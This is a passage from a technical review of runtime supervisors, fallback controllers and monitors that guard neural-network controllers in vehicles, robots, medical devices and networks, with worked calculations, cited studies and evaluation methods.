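Their simulated rover uses the second rule. It drives at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.8²/(2 · 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. It has to keep 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and another 0.01 metres allows for gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, the fallback controller must therefore take over before the measured distance falls below 0.41 metres. Control returns at

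5 · 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres.

The first term is the distance the rover can cover in five cycles of 0.1 seconds, so the network gets at least a few cycles before another switch can occur. Phan and colleagues note that the return rule does not affect safety, as long as it never permits a return when the switching condition holds. The module keeps testing every command after the return.

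The architecture also retrains the network while the fallback controller drives. The network keeps proposing commands, but they do not reach the plant. The training program simulates each command for one cycle and gives a large penalty to any that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. In 10,000 simulated trips, the fallback controller took over in 456 and drove for 70,974 cycles, with one update per cycle. On a separate set of 1,000 starting positions, retraining reduced the number of trips in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, more trips ran out of time than before it began. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results do not show how well the retrained network copes with a new course.

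A second simulation modeled an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. The fallback controller can only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose would stay above the lower safe limit with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. It initially led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 updates it did so in none.

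The supervisor's corrections can also spoil training if developers treat the corrected commands as the network's own choices. In a pendulum simulation, every test run of networks trained this way soon ended with an unrecoverable command. Networks that received a penalty for their own bad commands completed all 1,000 runs.

Retraining a controller during operation is hard to combine with checks on its hidden activations. Each of the rover's 70,974 updates changed the weights, so any stored activation ranges would have been out of date after the first update. The updates did not affect limits on distances and speeds.

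A return rule based on the plant's state can also give control back to a network that is still faulty. If a bit flip corrupted a weight and triggered the alarm, the fallback controller may bring the plant back to the middle of the recoverable region, but the weight will still be wrong. After a failed check on an intermediate output, the supervisor should also require the network to pass a known-answer test and to produce acceptable values for some time while the fallback controller is still controlling the plant.

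### Two domains on one chip

Simplex protects the plant only if the decision module keeps working when the network's software fails. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision module from the network with a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The "rich domain" runs the network under Linux. The "safe domain" reads the sensors needed for safety, runs the monitor and the fallback controller, and drives the motors. The network can only place its proposed command in a shared buffer, and the safe domain decides whether to use it.

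They first tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to balance upright. The network has 128 hidden neurons and proposes the motor's input. The monitor calculates a single number from the state x, which consists of two angles and two angular speeds:

xᵀPx.

The matrix P defines an ellipsoid inside the fallback controller's recoverable region. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes xᵀPx, where x is the system's deviation from the balance point. This value is 0 at the balance point and 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the fallback controller when the value reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. Because the value grows with the square of the deviation, the fallback controller has to reduce a deviation to about a third of its size at the boundary before the network regains control. The monitor also switches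 to the fallback controller if the network's commands stop arriving on time.

In the published example, someone pushes the pendulum, the network drives it towards instability, and the fallback controller recovers it. This shows how the mechanism works but gives no failure rate. The monitor tests the present state rather than the predicted one, so a bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it never happened in their experiments. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region.

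Computing time was indeed scarce. The slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges between the domains, including the network's calculation, took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. At one exchange per cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run could well include an exchange that exceeds the limit. The monitor's calculation took less than half a microsecond.

The second system was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor course using distances from a laser scanner. The fallback controller limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and 1 m/s in a middle zone, and stopped it in an inner zone. After a stop, a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond cycle.

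The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. Its speed commands could normally reach only 1 m/s, so the outer two limits had never applied. They applied during the attack, and the rover finished the course without stopping. The side zones are a weaker point. Nesti and colleagues kept them small to avoid false alarms in a corridor two metres wide, and justified this with the network's normal limit of 1 m/s. The attack allowed commands of up to 2 m/s, and one successful run does not establish that the small zones are wide enough at that speed.

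Both monitors check the state of the plant or its surroundings, not an intermediate output of the network. Nesti and colleagues say that a monitor in the safe domain could also read the network's activations, but they did not test this. Their rover's monitor and network also use the same laser distances, so a faulty scanner could give both wrong readings. Two of the authors have board seats or shares in the company that makes the hypervisor, and a third works there. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the isolation has drawbacks, since the rover's safe domain took two of the four processor cores and dividing the devices between the domains took several attempts.

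### Fitting the reaction into the available time

A correct reaction can still come too late. The supervisor protects the plant only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(react) ≤ t(tolerated),

where the right-hand side is the time from the start of the fault until the plant becomes unsafe. The reaction ends when the fallback command has taken effect on the plant, not when the program sends it.

Scholz and colleagues allowed the motor's speed to deviate for 10 milliseconds. Suppose the drive also tolerates a wrong angle for 10 milliseconds in total, and the fallback estimator needs 2 milliseconds to restore the torque. A check in every 100-microsecond cycle detects a fault within 0.1 milliseconds. With another 0.1 milliseconds for the decision, the total is 2.2 milliseconds. The magnetic switch that sends one pulse per turn can take 10 milliseconds to reveal an offset at 6,000 rpm, which brings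 the total to 12.1 milliseconds and is too long. At 1,000 rpm it can take 60 milliseconds. The switch may still help find faults that the drive tolerates longer, but it cannot be the only protection against an offset.

### Counting repeated failures

Supervisors often wait for several failures before they react. AUTOSAR explains that reacting to a brief disturbance, for example by restarting a control unit, can do more harm than the disturbance itself.

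At 10,000 checks a second, a false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000 per check gives one false alarm a second on average. If the supervisor reacts only after three failures in a row, and the failures are independent, the chance falls to (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion, which gives about one false alarm every three years.

Successive errors are rarely independent. The rotor moves only a few degrees between two checks, so the network receives nearly the same input and tends to make nearly the same error. Suppose one check in 10,000 still fails, but half of all failures lead straight to another one. Failures then come in runs of two on average, and one run begins every two seconds. A quarter of the runs last at least three cycles:

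| Failures in a row required | Extra delay | Time between false alarms, independent | Time between false alarms, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 1 cycle | 2.8 hours | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 2 cycles | 3.2 years | 8 seconds |

The predicted three years drops to eight seconds, so developers have to measure how long the runs last in recorded data instead of multiplying the probabilities.

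The delay has to fit into the tolerated time. Two extra cycles take 0.2 milliseconds in the motor drive, which it can tolerate, but 0.2 seconds in the car with a 0.1-second cycle. If the network proposes 2 m/s² at a speed of 20 m/s and the car accelerates for three cycles instead of one before it brakes, the gap it needs rises from 36.0 to 41.5 metres. If engineers add a counter without adjusting the limit, the braking formula's guarantee no longer holds.

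A rule that requires consecutive failures also misses a fault that appears in every second check. AUTOSAR describes a counter that rises with each failure and falls with each success. If both steps are one point, the alternating fault only moves the counter between 0 and 1 and is still missed. If the counter instead rises by two, falls by one and triggers an alarm at six, it detects three consecutive failures in the third cycle and the alternating fault in the ninth.

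While the counter is rising, the supervisor must still handle each rejected value. In the motor drive, it can extrapolate the angle for those few cycles and switch to the conventional estimator only when the counter reaches its threshold. Where a single bad value can cause an accident, the supervisor must replace it immediately, and only a more drastic step, such as switching the network off for the rest of the trip, can wait for the counter.

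### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers faults in hardware and conventional software. It grades risks from A to D. According to Scholz and colleagues, it prescribes methods for software, such as static analysis and fault injection, instead of setting failure rates, and these methods become stricter with the grade. In Part 6, on software, the error-detection mechanisms include plausibility checks and range checks on input and output data. Checks on the physically meaningful signals between the parts of a controller fit this description. The standard doesn't cover failures caused by inadequate training data, so a developer can use it to justify the supervisor's code but not the network.

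ISO/PAS 8800 addresses that gap for AI in road vehicles. Scholz and colleagues describe its guidance on data sets, testing AI components, safety measures in operation and the argument that the whole system is safe. The standard also emphasises that the safety goals must hold on the device where the network is deployed. This means retesting the supervisor's limits on the converted network, since a range recorded on a desktop computer may no longer fit.

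Neither standard is specifically about a conventional safety function that guards an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the technical report TR 5469, is meant to cover this, but it was still in preparation in spring 2026. The German standards institute DIN listed part 1 as a project, and Serbia's standards institute listed part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes the use of conventional technology to keep a system with AI safe, and the effect of security threats on that safety. Part 1 is to set requirements for processes, methods and architectures, and developers are to apply it together with the existing functional-safety standards. TR 5469 contains only guidance, so for now developers have to make their own case that their checks and reactions are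 sufficient.

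## How much safety the checks add

The case that developers have to make for a supervisor rests on four premises:

1. Every dangerous failure of the learned controller moves at least one checked value out of its safe domain.
2. The limits of the safe domain fit the present situation.
3. The supervisor sees true data about the plant and its surroundings.
4. The reaction arrives in time and is itself safe.

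If all four assumptions hold, the supervisor stops every dangerous failure before it does harm. Each assumption fails in some cases, so in practice the checks lower the rate of accidents instead of ruling them out. How much they lower it depends on both the supervisor and the network it supervises.

### Failures that pass the checks

A constant offset in the rotor angle passes both the norm check and the change limit, so the first premise is false for that drive unless the drive has a second angle signal. Conventional software has the same problem, as the accident on Qantas flight 72 showed.

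On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. Its flight computers had acted on false values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

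Three units supplied this angle independently, and the computers compared them. Normally they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these deviated significantly from the other two values, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. Simulations by Airbus, which ATSB describes in the full report, reproduced the first dive as follows:

1. Unit 1 sends a brief false value, a spike. The computers notice the disagreement and hold the earlier value of 2.3°.
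2. After 1.2 seconds the hold ends, just as unit 1 is sending another spike, of 50.6°. The computers go back to the average of the two units, about 26°.
3. The spike ends about 0.4 seconds later, but a rate limit lets the computers' value fall only gradually.
4. The computers respond to the apparently high angle by pushing the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks have no influence on the pitch.

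The computers would have rejected unit 1 for the rest of the flight if a spike had lasted more than a second, but these were shorter. No check covered the dangerous pattern of two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. None of the unit's built-in tests could detect this kind of fault in the air data, so the unit sent the spikes on as valid. The accident is also evidence against the fourth premise, because the computers accepted the false value when the protective hold ended.

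Switching to another computer did not prevent another dive. After the first dive, a self-check removed the first computer from control of the elevators, and a second one took over. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused the aircraft to dive again while the second computer was in control.

A check can be worth having even if it misses something. The ATSB calls the comparison very effective, and this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which its weakness affected an aircraft's path. That rate was within what the certification rules allowed for an effect of this severity, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. But this argument depends on the triggering fault being rare, and investigators knew of only three occurrences in 128 million hours of unit operation. Learned errors recur with the scenes that cause them, so developers cannot count on rarity. They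 have to inject dangerous failures, including failures that follow a pattern over time, to find those that pass every check.

### Limits that do not fit the situation

The car can hit an obstacle even when every check passes and every sensor is correct, if the brakes deliver less than the 6 m/s² used to calculate the braking limit. At 20 m/s, the supervisor allows the car to hold its speed if the gap is at least 35.3 metres. If the gap is exactly that and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² on a wet road, the car covers 2 metres in the cycle, starts braking 33.3 metres from the obstacle and hits it at √(20² − 2 · 3 · 33.3) ≈ 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h.

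Limits taken from data can go out of date. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used when people are wearing winter clothes. A check based on activation ranges recorded in summer may raise an alarm whenever someone is wearing a coat, even if the detector still recognises the person.

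One option is to set the limits for the worst conditions, but then the car drives on a dry road as if it were wet. Another is for the supervisor to compare the measured deceleration with the assumed one whenever the car brakes, and tighten the limits if the measured value is too low. This helps on the next approach but may come too late on the first, because the car has to brake before there is a deceleration to measure.

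### States the supervisor cannot tell apart

Even a supervisor with perfect limits acts on sensor readings rather than the true state. Suppose the network again proposes to hold 20 m/s. This is safe at a true gap of 35.8 metres and unsafe at 34.8 metres, but a noisy sensor may give the same reading for both.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, prove a limit on what any supervisor can achieve in such a case. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let β be the probability that the supervisor refuses it in the safe state, and α the probability that the supervisor permits something unsafe in the unsafe state. Let δ measure how well the available data separate the two states, from 0 if they produce the same readings equally often to 1 if their readings never overlap. (Formally, δ is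 the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event.) Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from the safe state, where the supervisor permits the action with probability 1 − β. Its decision depends only on the data, so moving to the unsafe state can lower this probability by at most δ. The supervisor therefore wrongly permits the action in the unsafe state with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

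If the distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, one reading gives δ ≈ 0.38 for gaps of 35.8 and 34.8 metres. A supervisor that permits the constant speed in 90% of cases at 35.8 metres will therefore also permit it in at least 52% of cases at 34.8 metres. Averaging four independent readings raises δ to 0.68 and lowers this minimum to 22%. However, the theorem applies to a state that stays fixed during the decision, and the car covers 2 metres in every cycle, so the readings have to be taken quickly or the supervisor has to correct them for the motion.

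With δ = 0, further measurements do not help. If a laser scanner gives the same readings for a closed glass door and an open doorway, a supervisor that lets the robot drive through 99% of open doorways will also let it drive into 99% of closed glass doors.

The theorem holds for any kind of plant or noise, but only if the two states call for different decisions. Wan and colleagues point out that this leaves several ways to operate safely. Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, such as by marking every glass door so that the scanner sees it. The supervisor can permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as creeping forward until a bumper touches something. If no such action exists, the fallback controller has to take over. The margin for sensor error in the braking limit is an example of the second approach, because it permits only what is safe in every state that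 the readings leave possible.

### False data from an attacker

Engineers can measure the size of noise, but an attacker chooses the errors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies mobile networks in which a learned controller balances the load between radio cells and a monitor relies partly on reports from handsets. The attacker can set up to q measurement channels to arbitrary values and can also influence the learned controller.

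Al-Eryani considers a monitor that hands over to the fallback controller only once the plant has left a trigger region. According to the theorem, this monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the plant's state can still be worked out after any 2q channels are removed, a property called 2q-sparse observability.

The number is 2q rather than q because the supervisor does not know which channels are false. If all the sensors measure the same distance, exposing one false reading by majority vote takes three sensors, and exposing two takes five. With fewer sensors, the attacker can arrange the readings so that the supervisor cannot tell whether the plant is in danger and the attacker's channels are false, or the plant is safe and different channels are false. A better detector or a faster computer would not help, because the readings are identical in both cases.

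The proof assumes a linear plant with a known model, no measurement noise and no delay before the fallback controller takes over. The "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller can drive the plant into the hidden dangerous state. With ordinary random noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety. The attacker also needs an accurate model of the plant. When Al-Eryani introduced a 1% error into the attacker's model, the attack became detectable in 92% of simulated cases. With a 0.5% error, it became detectable in 76%.

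The best defense is to add measurements the attacker cannot influence. In a simulated ring of six cells with two trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor tolerated one false handset channel. With three trusted counters, it tolerated all six, because the counters alone were enough to determine the state. The supervisor may also need less than the full state. When safety depended only on the total load, the ring with two counters tolerated three false channels instead of one.

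A monitor can also stay safe below the theorem's threshold if it uses the learned controller less. It checks every state that fits the readings and switches to the fallback controller as soon as any of them lies outside the trigger region. Without noise, the true state is always among them, so the monitor always switches when the true state leaves the region. But the attacker can then force a switch by driving the plant towards the boundary.

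### Reactions that cause accidents

Where stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway, the supervisor needs another reaction, which also has risks. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control back to a human driver is hazardous when the situation requires a fast response. They also note that for camera-based systems, it is hard to design a simple fallback controller that does not need a network to estimate the state.

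False alarms make this worse because they trigger the reaction when nothing is wrong. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli mention in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022) that hard braking can cause the vehicle behind to hit the car, which has happened often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. A better controller may trigger more of these interventions if it learns bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that the supervisor classifies as dangerous.

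Developers cannot always find a risk-free reaction, but they can compare the risk of a reaction with the risk of doing nothing. To do so, they need to know how many accidents the supervisor prevents and how many it causes.

### Coverage and the remaining failures

Let r be the rate of dangerous failures that the learned controller would cause alone, and c the coverage, the share of them that the supervisor detects in time to prevent harm. The rate that remains is

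r(1 − c).

In an invented example, a controller fails dangerously at a rate of r = 10⁻⁴ per hour and the coverage is c = 0.9, so the remaining rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the supervisor also raises one false alarm every 100 hours, and one false alarm in 1,000 causes an accident, it adds another 10⁻⁵ per hour. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice the rate calculated from coverage alone.

The formula is attractive because it seems to reduce testing. Developers would need about 300,000 accident-free hours of driving to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Measuring r and c separately takes much less driving, because the controller alone fails more often and developers can test the supervisor on many simulated hazards. If c were a fixed property of the supervisor, they could also reuse its measured value whenever they retrained the network.

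Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory, because coverage depends on which failures the controller produces. The next table continues the invented example with a retrained controller and gives rates in failures per 100,000 hours.

| | Original controller | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous failures | 10 | 2 |
| Failures the supervisor stops | 9 | 0.8 |
| Failures that remain | 1 | 1.2 |
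| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The retrained controller is five times safer on its own, with r = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the complete system is slightly less safe, with a remaining rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The system became less safe because retraining added failures that the supervisor misses, not because coverage fell. If retraining had only removed failures that the supervisor would have stopped anyway, coverage would still have fallen, to 0.5, but the remaining rate would have stayed at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

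### The simulated driving study

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this can happen. In the driving simulator CARLA, they trained a network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands and saved five versions at successive stages of training. The supervisor, which had no learned parts, used a separate laser scanner to track obstacles, estimated their relative speed from two consecutive scans, and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to stop.

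Each version drove 2,400 test scenarios, combining 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers first recorded every trip without the supervisor, until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed each trip with the supervisor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm could have slowed the car so much that the dangerous situation never arose, making the two runs impossible to compare. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that the supervisor prevented.

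The clearest comparison is between the second and the fifth version:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without supervisor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with supervisor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
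| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Version 5 was clearly safer than version 2 at every traffic level without the supervisor, but crashed more often at every level with it. The increase was only 4% in normal traffic, which could be chance, but 18% with twice the vehicles. With the supervisor, version 5 averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre; it would have averaged 0.107 if the coverage measured with version 2 had still applied.

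The supervisor still made each version safer, partly because the test gave it no way to cause accidents. With the supervisor, version 5 crashed less often than version 1, so training did not make the system less safe overall. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than a finished product would, and all five versions came from a single training run.

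The supervisor checked the car's surroundings, but the same reasoning applies to checks on intermediate outputs. If developers retrain a network until it rarely produces an impossible distance, more of its remaining failures will be distances that are plausible but wrong.

### When the guarantee survives a new network

Wan and colleagues give conditions under which developers can replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. The supervisor must calculate a set of permitted actions that, with high probability, contains no unsafe actions. The controller must be able to reach the actuators only through the supervisor, and engineers must have verified the fallback controller. The same upper bound on the probability of an accident then holds for every controller, even a malicious one. A poor controller only makes the fallback controller take over more often.

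The monitors that ModelPlex generates from a proof are close to this, because they accept only commands from a set that engineers have proved safe. The supervisor in the driving study had no such proof, so nothing limited how many crashes a new version could get past it. The bound also includes the probability that the assumptions behind the proof are wrong, which has to stay small whatever the controller does. If the assumed braking limit doesn't hold on wet roads, and a retrained network chooses routes with more of them, the old estimate of that probability no longer applies.

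Testing each proposed action separately is not enough if the network can keep making proposals until one is accepted. Suppose the supervisor has a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe action, and the network makes a new proposal after every rejection. If the errors are independent and all the proposals are unsafe, the chance that the supervisor accepts one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. The chance stays at 5% if the supervisor always accepts all the proposals or rejects them all, but developers would have to show that it does.

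### How to evaluate a supervisor

A monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs does not show how much safety it adds, because unfamiliar inputs may be harmless and familiar ones may be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues add that even a wrong output may not affect safety. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp will probably drive as it would have anyway, while one that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill someone.

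*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that are closer to a supervisor's purpose. Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost by using the monitor.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to an object-detection network for vision-based landing. Without a monitor, the network made errors on about 20% of the images. A combination of monitors for operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and likely model errors rejected about half of the error sources, with an availability cost of about 0.3. These figures are more informative than a detection rate alone, but they are measured per image rather than per landing. Ten bad images in a row may endanger an aircraft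 even if a single one would cause no trouble.

Only a closed-loop test, in which the supervisor's reaction changes what the plant does next, can show how much safety the checks add. Ferreira and colleagues describe such a test for an aircraft that taxis with the help of a network. In that test, the monitoring system prevented every case where the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. The emergency-braking simulations by Prebet and colleagues are also closed-loop, since they report both crashes and driving performance with and without the monitor.

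Al-Eryani compared five monitors in closed loop during the same attack on the simulated mobile network. The load had to stay below 1. Switching to the fallback controller earlier means using the learned one less.

| How the monitor decides | Highest load | Fallback controller takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | never |
| Uses the best fit to all readings | 0.77 | step 14 |
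| Switches as soon as the readings are ambiguous | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Switches if any possible state is outside the trigger region | 0.58 | step 13 |
| The same, but ignores the age of the readings | 18.5 | step 18 |

The third monitor keeps the load lowest, but it switches away from the learned controller eight steps earlier than the fourth, which is also safe. The last two monitors apply the same rule to the same readings, but one of them acts two steps after the load has passed its limit. A test that checked only whether they raised an alarm would give both a perfect score. The comparison covers a single attack and no normal operation, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

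The driving study, by contrast, counted false alarms but did not let them brake the car, so it could not measure how much they would reduce performance. The supervisor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds if the alarms are evenly spread. A car that braked that often would be unusable.

A complete evaluation runs each scenario in three ways: without the supervisor, with a supervisor that only records its alarms, and with one that acts on them. Suppose 40 of 1,000 trips end in a crash without the supervisor. When the supervisor acts on its alarms, four of those 40 trips still crash, and so do two that were safe before. The supervisor prevented 36 of the 40 original crashes, so its coverage is 90%, but the total number of crashes fell from 40 to 6, a reduction of only 85%. The developers should also report how much longer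 the trips took and how often the fallback controller was driving.

Forty crashes is a small sample for estimating coverage. With 36 of 40 prevented, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is about 76% to 97%, so between 3% and 24% of failures could get through. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the network and the supervisor together after every change to the network, which takes far more work than testing each one separately.
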